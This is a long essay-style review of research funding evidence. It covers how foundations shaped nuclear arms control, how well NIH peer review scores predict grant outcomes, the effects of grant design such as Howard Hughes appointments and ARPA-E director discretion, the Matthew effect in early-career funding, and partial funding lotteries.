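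Foundations have also paid for work on disarmament. Ploughshares, which raises money for work on nuclear risk, has supported two campaigns that won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to its *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). According to the John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*, the fund began paying advocates in 1988 who wanted every nuclear power to cut its arsenal, though its main grantees included the Carnegie Endowment and other established centers. MacArthur made "challenging nuclear deterrence theory" one of the four aims of its closing program. Even Nunn and Perry, who were part of Carnegie's circle, moved beyond managing nuclear arsenals in 2007, when they joined two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, in a newspaper article calling for a world without nuclear weapons.

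The two camps also measure success differently. Onderco's study, which Carnegie funded and which drew on more than 40 interviews, found that people close to ICAN were delighted with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which their campaigning had done much to bring about. Arms controllers in the United States and parts of Western Europe were mostly despondent, because they judged themselves by agreements such as the one with Iran, which were collapsing. The ban treaty has not yet led to any disarmament, so foundations that preferred arms control did not obviously pass over a more effective alternative, although abolitionists could reply that nobody has ever funded them on the same scale.

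Nunn-Lugar also makes the distinction less clear. It was a program for managing weapons, but by the end of the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up all of theirs. (Since Russia's invasion, Bill Clinton has said he feels terrible about persuading Ukraine to do so. Mariana Budjeryn, who has studied the decision for nearly a decade, thinks Ukraine was right.)

The foundations probably narrowed the field somewhat, but much of this would have happened without them because of the audience the researchers had to persuade. Carter needed the votes of senators who had just rejected aid to the Soviet Union, and he was offering them a way to keep weapons out of the wrong hands. If he had also proposed abolishing America's arsenal, he would have lost their support, whoever had paid for the study.

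## Can peer review pick the most valuable projects? Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health

Warren Weaver, Eric Wanner and Jane Wales chose grantees largely on their own judgment, but government agencies mostly rely on peer review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a good place to test peer review because it funds more biomedical research than anyone else and has decades of review scores to compare with what the grants produced.

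The question is how well the scores predict the later value of the work, which is called their predictive validity. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals but have little idea which of two good ones will do better. They may also rank good proposals fairly well but miss the rare project that changes a field. Much of the argument about whether peer review "works" comes from treating these different abilities as one.

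### From scores to a payline

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the usual review procedure. At least three members of a panel, which NIH calls a study section, read each application and give it a score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the better average scores. After discussing an application, all members score it, including those who weren't assigned to read it closely, and NIH averages their scores.

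Some study sections score more harshly than others, so NIH converts an application's average score into a percentile. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) defines this as the percentage of a study section's applications that scored as well or better. If 11 of 100 applications score better than yours, yours is at the 12th percentile. Lower percentiles are better.

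NIH consists of separate institutes for cancer, aging, drug abuse and so on, and each decides what to fund. Until recently, about half of them set a payline, the percentile score up to which applications are normally funded (NIH, 2025). An application at the 12th percentile would normally be funded by an institute with a payline at the 15th percentile, but not by one with a payline at the 10th.

Paylines were never completely strict. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4 percent. It funded about 95 percent of those in the top ten percentiles, 57 percent of those just inside the 20th percentile, and about 3 percent of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15 percent of the grants went to applications that would not have been funded if NIH had followed the ranking.

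### What ten percentile points predict

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews the evidence on whether proposals with better scores lead to better research. In the largest study, from 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers, and the patents that followed. They left out rejected applications because money itself helps scientists publish, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would have credited the reviewers with the effect of the grants.

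Reviewers might simply reward applicants with impressive records, who would have done well anyway. NIH could then save everyone a lot of time by ranking CVs. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications and citations, degrees, years of experience, previous NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. The scores still predicted results. These are the differences that went with a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points:

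| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Publications | 7 percent fewer |
| Citations | 15 percent fewer |
| Papers among the most-cited 5 percent | 16 percent fewer |
| Papers among the most-cited 1 percent | 19 percent fewer |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent | 22 percent fewer |
| Patents | 14 percent fewer |

The gap in citations was about 20 percent before Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's record. Adjusting for past publications explained some of the gap, but also adjusting for experience, earlier grants and institution made almost no difference. So the reviewers probably learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

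### An AUC of 0.54

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because by then NIH seldom set a payline beyond the 20th. Within that range, the percentile accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in citations. Even a perfect score guaranteed little. Of 1,987 grants at percentile zero, 334 produced no citations at all, or 17 percent. (Some of those scientists may have published papers without acknowledging the grant.)

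Fang and colleagues also divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half, and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half has a better score than one from the less-cited half, with ties counted as 0.5. It would be 1 if the scores separated the halves perfectly and 0.5 if they were no better than a coin toss. NIH's percentiles had an AUC of 0.54, so a funder using them to guess the more-cited grant in 100 such pairs would get about 54 right.

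These findings are compatible with Li and Agha's, because an average difference can be large while individual results remain almost unpredictable. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point increase therefore corresponds to 96 fewer citations, about a third of the average in the full data, but the standard deviation across grants was 574 citations. A difference of 96 matters to an agency that makes thousands of awards, but it's nearly useless for choosing between two applications.

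The AUC also doesn't measure the size of a success. The dividing line between the two halves was 128 citations, so a grant with 130 counts the same as one with 5,000. Li and Agha found the scores most informative about very highly cited papers, but the AUC captures little of that information.

Clancy suspects the disagreement comes from how the two groups handled citation counts. Fang and colleagues used raw counts, so a few enormous successes could dominate the results. With logarithms, going from 10 citations to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which Clancy thinks suits such lopsided data better. That's a fair point about the share of variation explained, but it can't account for the AUC, because taking logarithms doesn't change which grants are in the top half.

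Fang and colleagues suspect that even the weak correlation they found between scores and citations is overstated. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines tightened. Recent grants therefore tended to have both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers couldn't predict which projects would be cited more. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

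The reanalysis has a bigger limitation, called range restriction. A test looks much less accurate if we only see the people who did well on it. In a made-up example, reviewers rank proposals perfectly by their prospects. A proposal's average value is 100 minus its percentile, and luck adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability. A proposal at the 5th percentile averages 95 and one at the 85th averages 15, so luck can't reverse their order. But a proposal at the 15th percentile averages 85, and it will beat the one at the 5th whenever it is lucky and the other isn't (105 against 75), which happens a quarter of the time. Over all 100 percentiles, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.82. Over the top 20 it falls to 0.28, even though the reviewers and the effect of luck haven't changed.

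Lindner and Nakamura give an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the course, but the correlation fell to 0.18 when the calculation included only the 13 percent of applicants with the best scores.

The low figures from Fang and colleagues therefore show very little about whether NIH's reviewers can recognize a bad proposal. They are much more relevant to an institute's choices near its payline, because the proposals there always lie in a narrow range. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could just identify the top 20 percent and let NIH choose among those by lot or according to its priorities.

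### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

Reviewers can't predict much about an application's value if they don't agree on its quality. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 real applications in panels that followed NIH's procedure. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written critiques. An application's evaluation seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

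Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it did not lead different panels to agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two members of the team, Carnes and Pier (2017), reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After the panels met, agreement among members of the same panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels on the same applications was -0.05, no better than chance.

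One reason is that reviewers use the scale differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that, according to the researchers, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. For example, two reviewers might find the same four weaknesses, but one gives a 2 and the other a 5.

The experiment also covered a narrow range of quality. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some immediately and some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were separating good proposals from excellent ones, and would presumably have agreed more if some had been terrible. However, agreement was also low in a larger experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded.

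The newest evidence, from Norway, is a little more encouraging. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or other circumstances. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 usually considered good. Earlier studies they cite put the reliability of a single reviewer's score at roughly 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

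Finding better reviewers would probably not solve this. Only 3.1 percent of the disagreement in the Norwegian data came from stable habits of particular reviewers. Subject specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

Some disagreement among reviewers is useful, since people with different expertise notice different things. A funder can use that information if it reads the reviews, but loses most of it by averaging the scores and treating an application at the 11th percentile as better than one at the 13th.

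### Grants that the stimulus rescued

To find out what reviewers miss, researchers need to see what happens when proposals that fell short are funded anyway. The US economic stimulus law of 2009 unintentionally provided such a test. It gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, and NIH used about $1.7 billion of it for some 4,500 projects that reviewers had rated well but that it could not otherwise have afforded.

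Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these projects with those NIH had funded from its regular budget. The rescued projects' papers had 13.8 percent less impact per dollar, measured by citations. The regular projects were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5 percent. The two groups did not differ overall in the number of papers per dollar, but among NIH's standard research grants, the regular projects produced more.

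The projects that reviewers preferred did somewhat better, as Li and Agha would predict. But the gap was small, given that only one of the two groups included the very best-scored applications. It also nearly vanished when Park and colleagues adjusted for features such as team size, the team's recent grant money and its institution's record of winning grants. This seems to conflict with Li and Agha's finding that scores provide information beyond what is in a CV. However, comparing two batches is cruder than comparing individual scores, so Park and colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

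The difference may disappear closer to the cutoff. In a webinar that NIH (2026) held in August, Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said her institute had used stimulus money to fund applications that narrowly missed the cutoff. When it later compared them with its usual grants, it "could not find differences". A comparison near the cutoff can't show whether a proposal at the 2nd percentile is better than one at the 40th, so it doesn't support Volkow's broader conclusion that the score is not predictive of success.

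Gowder describes a similar study of NIH's grants to small businesses, in which 19 companies funded by the stimulus did about as well on most measures as 479 funded in the normal way. With only 19 companies, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

### Are citations a fair test?

Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH center that organizes most of its reviews, so they had some interest in defending the system, but their objection to judging reviewers by citations is serious. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument. They cite only a small fraction of the relevant work, and they favor studies with strong positive results over equally relevant ones that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who gives a flashy but unreliable project a low score may therefore be doing the job well but look like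 a poor forecaster when judged by citations.

NIH also changes projects after the review. In the 2007 and 2008 data, it cut budgets and shortened projects, most of all for grants with the worst scores. Its staff may also ask applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers found. A project at the 30th percentile may then succeed because reviewers correctly identified its weaknesses and the applicants fixed them.

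According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores, leave their plans unchanged, and judge the results by their validity as well as their influence. Such a test would be hard to win support for, because NIH would have to spend public money on proposals that its own reviewers thought were poor and forbid the applicants to improve them.

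Their objection weakens the case for reviewers as much as the case against them. Reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work belong to the same community, so they may favor the same fashionable topics. If so, review scores could predict citations better than they predict value. Citations are an especially doubtful measure for anyone trying to start a field, since most of the people who might cite the work have not joined the field yet.

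Review scores would still predict value imperfectly if there were a better measure of it than citations. Clancy accepts that citations are noisy, which makes every correlation with them look weaker, but points out that other things predict citations more strongly than review scores do. The evidence that reviewers disagree doesn't depend on citations. A score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues report a reliability of 0.26 for single reviewers at Austria's science fund, so such a reviewer's scores could not have a correlation above 0.51 with the true value of the research, even if that value could be measured perfectly.

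### Rejecting weak proposals

Reviewers are probably best at rejecting weak work. It's hard to show this with NIH's results, because NIH rarely funds proposals its reviewers dislike. But reviewers agree more about which proposals to turn down than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* measured how often two reviewers would put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications and on only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones.

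Part of that gap comes from the scoring scale. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers could differ widely about how bad a proposal was and still both reject it. Agreement on what to reject is enough for a funder who only wants to remove weak proposals.

Peer review can also be tested at academic journals, because rejected papers usually appear elsewhere. Clancy describes a study in which the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna examined about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Among the rejected papers, those with better reviews went on to receive more citations, so the reviews were informative even well below the threshold for acceptance. This is only indirect support for grant review, because a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan.

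Reviewers seem to be poor at predicting which proposals will fail among those that pass the first screen. Li and Agha found no sign that grants with better scores produced fewer papers with low citation counts. Park and colleagues found that projects funded only because of the stimulus were no more likely than regular ones to publish nothing. The screen may already have removed the obvious failures, or failure in research may depend mostly on things nobody can see in advance.

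### Spotting rare great work

Li and Agha found that among the best-scored grants, reviewers' scores helped predict which would produce very highly cited papers. After adjusting for the applicant and the field, grants near percentile zero, the best score, produced about five more papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent per hundred grants than those near the 10th percentile. That difference doubles the average rate. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the score made almost no difference to the number of such papers.

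Clancy is not very impressed by a doubling, and thinks that with really accurate reviewers, a top-scored grant might have been something like ten times as likely as an average one to produce a hit. A doubling is still better than choosing at random. But the estimate covers only grants that NIH funded, so it doesn't show how many great projects the panels turned away. They may also have rejected some of the best work, as three leading medical journals did. In a sample of submissions to those journals that Clancy discusses, the 14 papers that later became the most cited had all been rejected.

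Very original proposals may have particular trouble in peer review. The trial listed by the Innovation Growth Lab found that evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores in a real grant competition at a research university. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, in 2,130 pairings, so the lower scores can't have come from novel proposals happening to reach harsher evaluators. But the scores alone don't show whether the novel proposals deserved better, since many new ideas are bad.

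In NIH's webinar, Volkow made a similar complaint from inside the agency. She said that her institute saw many applications with very high scores that proposed essentially what it had already funded for years. She added that reviewers are more comfortable when they can predict what a project will yield.

Averaging reviewers' scores can make the problem worse. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals, and 1 is the best possible score. All three give a competent proposal a 2, while two give an unusual one a 1 and the third gives it a 6. The unusual proposal averages 2.7 and loses, although two of the three reviewers preferred it. A funder who sees only the averages won't know that the reviewers disagreed.

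Park and colleagues found some evidence against the view that NIH prefers safe projects. Regular projects varied more in their impact than those funded only because of the stimulus, and the stimulus projects were more likely to be led by people who had held NIH grants before. If panels strongly preferred safe projects by familiar people, we would expect the opposite. But both groups had received good reviews, so the comparison leaves out any project that was too strange to be reviewed well.

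Reviewers seem to recognize some exceptional work, at least when it looks like good science to people already in the field. A new field has few such people and no settled standards, so NIH's results probably overstate how well the same kind of panel could pick projects there.

### NIH drops the payline

NIH has now accepted that its scores can't separate close competitors. In January 2026 its institutes stopped using paylines. They must now consider the written reviews along with their own priorities and other factors, which gives program officers more discretion. In August, NIH proposed hiding final scores and percentiles from applicants and from the staff who choose the grants. Panels would still score applications, but NIH would report only whether each one was in the top quarter ("most competitive"), the second quarter ("competitive") or the bottom half ("not discussed").

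Funding has also become scarcer. DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous scientist who has served on NIH panels, reports in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that the success rate fell from about 20 percent in recent years to about 13 percent in fiscal year 2025. NIH funded virtually all applications only up to the 4th percentile, down from about the 9th. The panels are also overloaded. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for a single round, and most panels now discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications.

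The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected to hiding the scores. It conceded that the scores may not distinguish between two closely ranked applications, but argued that they can still show an important difference between an application near the top of a panel's list and one near the bottom.

NIH's three categories would preserve the difference between the top and the bottom of the list and stop anyone from treating a gap between the 12th and 14th percentiles as meaningful, which fits the evidence well. But within the top category, an application at the 1st percentile would look the same as one at the 24th. At a success rate of 13 percent, NIH would have to reject roughly half of that group without knowing which applications the panel had liked best. Li and Agha found the scores most useful at the very top, and even Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned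 more citations than the rest. NIH could keep that information without the false precision by giving the top few percent their own category.

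## What grant design does to researchers: long awards, officer discretion and targeted calls

Besides choosing how to score proposals, funders decide how long a grant lasts, who makes the final choice, and whether applicants can pick their own topics. Any of these decisions might change what researchers work on, or only who stays in research.

### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his past work, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH funded the application and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose the grant if he had no strong results in time. The project succeeded, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

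Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce their question of whether scientists take such gambles more often when their funder tolerates failure. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that spent almost $700 million a year on research and education. Universities nominate scientists, and the institute appoints them for about five years, usually with at least one renewal. It funds "people, not projects", so the scientists can change direction whenever they like. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years.

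The institute is also lenient at first. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and 28 percent of the remainder after the second. A scientist's output helped predict the second renewal decision but not the first. Anyone who loses an appointment gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

Hughes investigators are already leading scientists when the institute appoints them, so ordinary scientists are a poor comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but relied mainly on NIH funding. Even so, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent before their appointment, against 3.7 for the prizewinners.

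To deal with this, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and papers led. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, then gave the most weight to the prizewinners who most resembled investigators. A prizewinner with an estimated 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

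On this comparison, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39 percent, papers among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups performed similarly for about three years and a gap appeared only after four or five, so a funder who evaluated the program at the end of year three would have concluded that it had no effect.

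Azoulay and colleagues also counted hits and flops. A hit was a paper cited more than the scientist's best earlier paper, and a flop was one cited less than the worst, after adjusting for year of publication. The investigators had more of both, including about 35 percent more flops. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign that the program encouraged risk, since merely picking rising stars should not have produced more failures.

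That evidence is weaker than it looks because the investigators also published about a quarter more papers in total, estimated with the same weighting methods, which accounts for most of the extra flops. Any one paper was only slightly more likely to flop. The evidence on topics supports the same conclusion but is also modest. About 8.5 percent of the subject keywords on the investigators' later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prizewinners.

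The study's main weakness is that the institute did not choose investigators at random, so its jury may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. The program also combines long terms with freedom, detailed feedback from eminent scientists and a lot of money, so a foundation that copied only the five-year term might get much less out of it. The investigators also did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH's grantees.

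### ARPA-E's program directors

The Hughes institute lets scientists choose their direction, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives similar freedom to its own staff. It hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. Each director designs a program around a technical goal, invites proposals and recommends which to fund. Outside reviewers score the full proposals, but according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency does not strictly follow their ranking.

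Warren Weaver worked in much the same way, but nobody scored the proposals he turned down. ARPA-E kept its reviewers' scores, so Goldstein and Kearney could see where directors departed from them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) analyzes 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most with two to four reviews. For each program, it identifies the proposals that would have won if ARPA-E had funded those with the highest average scores. One battery program, for instance, funded nine of its 74 proposals, so the nine with the highest averages would have won.

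Directors took the scores into account but did not follow them closely. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent had scored below the cutoff. The figure would have been closer to 69 percent if directors had ignored the scores altogether.

Directors also tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose one proposal gets 3.5 out of 5 from all three reviewers and another gets 5, 3.5 and 2. Both average 3.5, but Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that the second was about 20 percentage points more likely to win. The advantage seems to have come from having a champion, a reviewer who scored the proposal highly. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the highest score, the lowest made no detectable difference. When they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically clear, but the preference for a champion got stronger.

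The written reviews mattered too. Among proposals with the same average score, directors favored those that a reviewer had called "creative", a word used in only 2 percent of reviews. Some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They also wanted a mix of technical approaches within each program, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 165 projects are too few to rule out a sizable difference. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that had received one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so those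 scores may sometimes have been justified.

Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. Even the oldest projects were only six years old when the data ended, while ARPA-E hopes to transform the energy system over decades. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded. The study is good evidence that discretion changes which proposals get money, but nobody yet knows whether the directors' choices were better.

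Directors may have their largest influence before any proposals arrive. The battery program asked for systems costing about $250 per kilowatt-hour when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200, so applicants needed an idea for reaching that target. The best evidence on how far researchers will change their work to suit such a call comes from NIH.

### The price of a new topic

NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls with money set aside for particular subjects. Its staff say they use these calls to cover areas where NIH has no active grants. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics in response to such calls.

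Myers used software to measure how closely the text of each call resembled each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Of 20 million possible pairings of scientist and call, only about 11,000 led to an application. A larger budget attracted more applicants, but similarity to their existing work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

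Myers uses scientists' responses to money and to distance from their own work to calculate how much more funding would make a more distant call equally attractive. Compensating for a drop of one standard deviation in the similarity between a call and a scientist's work takes about four times the expected funding.

That is a surprisingly high price for a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. Most outsiders would say the virologist had not changed subject.

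The abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of getting a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. If that extra million quadruples the original sum, the original sum was about $333,000. A foundation with $4 million a year could then support 12 scientists on the projects they would have chosen anyway, or three who each shift their research by one standard deviation.

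This example assumes that the odds of winning stay the same. But Myers's estimate is about expected funding, which depends on the odds as well as the size of the grant. A scientist with a 20 percent chance of a $400,000 grant can expect $80,000 on average. The funder could quadruple that by offering a 20 percent chance of $1.6 million or an 80 percent chance of $400,000. If scientists care only about the average, the two offers are equally attractive, but each grant in the second costs the funder a quarter as much. A program officer who approaches scientists privately and nearly promises them the money may therefore redirect them much more cheaply than an open competition can.

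The targeted grants in Myers's data were only about 9 percent larger in their first year than ordinary grants in the same research areas, far short of four times as large, so NIH was presumably attracting people who were already close to the topic. Myers also finds that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

The exact multiple is uncertain. NIH often aims its calls at subjects that scientists have neglected. If scientists avoid those subjects for reasons other than distance from their own work, Myers's figure overstates the cost of moving. Applicants can also describe their old work in the language of the call, so they may be moving even less than the software measures.

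The price of redirecting researchers probably also varies between fields. NIH's applicants could always enter its open competitions, and a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Researchers with no other funder and little equipment to replace should be cheaper to redirect, as should students, who have not yet specialized. Still, the estimate suggests that Simon Flexner worried too much about Rockefeller grants luring scientists away from their own subjects, at least in the case of established scientists.

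### Just above and just below the line

If moving established scientists is so expensive, a funder might do better to influence who becomes established. Sociologists call the tendency of early success to bring further success "cumulative advantage", or the Matthew effect. The effect is hard to measure because people who win early grants may simply be better researchers.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt dealt with this in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018) by using a cutoff, as Ganguli did for the Soros grants. They compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff for a Dutch early-career grant. Over the next eight years, those just below won about half as much research money as those just above. Applicants who narrowly won in the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 50 percent more likely to be professors by 2018 than those who narrowly lost (Bol, *Inequality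 in science funding*, 2018).

Part of the funding gap arose because the near-losers applied for fewer grants afterwards, so reviewer bias can't explain all of it. A funder can cheaply address this drop in applications by telling people who narrowly missed that they were close and should try again, which is one of the remedies Bol suggests.

*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant early in their careers, between 1990 and 2005, with scientists who narrowly missed one. The near-miss scientists had a more than 10 percent chance of leaving the NIH system for good, but those who stayed went on to outperform the narrow winners. Northwestern University's *Science proves that what doesn't kill you makes you stronger* (2019) presented this as a counter to the Matthew effect, in which early success brings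 further success.

An alternative explanation is that the weakest near-misses left. If the future work of 100 near-misses would be worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 points, their average would be 50.5. If the bottom ten quit, the average among the rest would rise to 55.5, although nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues concluded that such screening did not explain all of the advantage, and that the setback itself seemed to make people better.

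A much larger study has since made that conclusion doubtful. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated both analyses on 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. The Matthew effect held up across funders and methods, and for applicants far from the payline. The benefit of a setback also appeared, but it depended on the funder and the method and did not extend to applicants in general.

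Traag and colleagues think it probably comes from who applies again. They measured people's citations at the time of a later application. Rejected applicants were especially likely to reapply if their work had become well cited in the meantime, so those in the data are unusually successful. This selection is subtler than the weakest people quitting science, because someone can stay in research without ever applying again.

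The Dutch and American results are therefore compatible. Bol and colleagues measured how much money narrow winners and near-losers later received, including people who stopped applying. Wang and colleagues measured how well the work of those who carried on did. Rejection can cost the whole group money and still leave a smaller group with better records. This can happen even if rejection helps no one, and a funder would be unwise to reject promising people in the hope of making them more resilient.

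Science|Business reports that in the data used by Traag and colleagues, 26 percent of early winners won a later grant, compared with 15 percent of early applicants who were rejected. Some of that gap must reflect differences in ability, since it covers all applicants and not just those near the funding cutoff. The results of Britain's early-career awards also suggest that a career advantage does not imply better science.

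### Changing problems by choosing people

Of these funding choices, early grants have the best-supported effect, which is on careers. It has appeared in many programs, and the comparisons of applicants near the payline are fairly convincing. The evidence that funders can change what researchers work on is weaker. Myers shows convincingly that established scientists resist changing topic, though the fourfold figure may not apply outside NIH. The Hughes program seems to have made elite scientists somewhat more exploratory, but they chose the new directions themselves, so long awards are a poor way to steer a field towards a particular problem. ARPA-E's directors changed which ideas got funded, but Goldstein and Kearney did not test whether applicants would have pursued the same ideas elsewhere.

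A funder who wants more work on a particular problem should therefore usually look for people who already want to work on it, especially early-career researchers. If those people then win grants and permanent posts more easily, the field's agenda will shift even though hardly anyone has changed topic. That could be far cheaper than paying established scientists to move.

It could also make a funder's early mistakes last. Suppose two equally good young researchers favor different approaches, and a program officer with enough money for one picks more or less at random. The winner then has a better chance of becoming a professor and training students, while the loser may stop applying. Ten years later, the winner's approach could look stronger only because more people are working on it.

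## Lotteries among fundable proposals

A program officer who can't tell which of two good proposals is better will still pick one, perhaps because the applicant's name is familiar, so some funders now draw lots instead. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, may fund the best outright, and leave the choice among the rest to chance. More than a dozen funders have used or tested partial lotteries, and 11 of the schemes began after 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese report on a feature in Nature.

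Supporters of lotteries argue that once proposals clear a quality bar, their review scores carry little information. NIH's results near its funding cutoff give some support to this claim. If it is right, ranking these proposals wastes a lot of work and mainly creates room for bias. But even a little information can be very useful if good projects differ greatly in value.

### Fang and Casadevall's modified lottery

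Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, described how NIH could run such a lottery. Panels would first decide which applications were worth funding, perhaps the top 20 to 30 percent if NIH had money for 10 percent. A computer would assign each of these a random number, and NIH would fund them in that order until the money ran out. Unfunded applications from this group would enter the next draw four months later unrevised, though nobody could have more than one application in a draw. New investigators could have a separate draw with better odds.

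Under a lottery, panels would no longer have to meet to argue over rankings, and would write critiques only for the applications they turned down. At the time, NIH's review center was spending $110 million a year to have more than 24,000 scientists review about 75,000 applications.

The repeated draws help applicants less than they seem to. Suppose 100 applications arrive each round, 25 qualify and NIH can fund 10. Each qualifying application has a 40 percent chance in the first draw. The 15 that lose join 25 new ones in the second draw, so the chance falls to 25 percent. In the third it is 18 percent. The pool will keep growing unless fewer new applications arrive or the panels set a higher standard. The number of new applications might well fall, since many of today's are rewritten versions of earlier ones.

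Fang and Casadevall see fairness as the main benefit of a lottery. When a funder can pay for only one application in ten, a single hostile reviewer can block a proposal, and a few such reviewers can influence what a whole field works on. A random draw removes this bias, but only from the final choice. Reviewers still decide which proposals enter, and a panel that dislikes unfamiliar work can keep it out of the draw.

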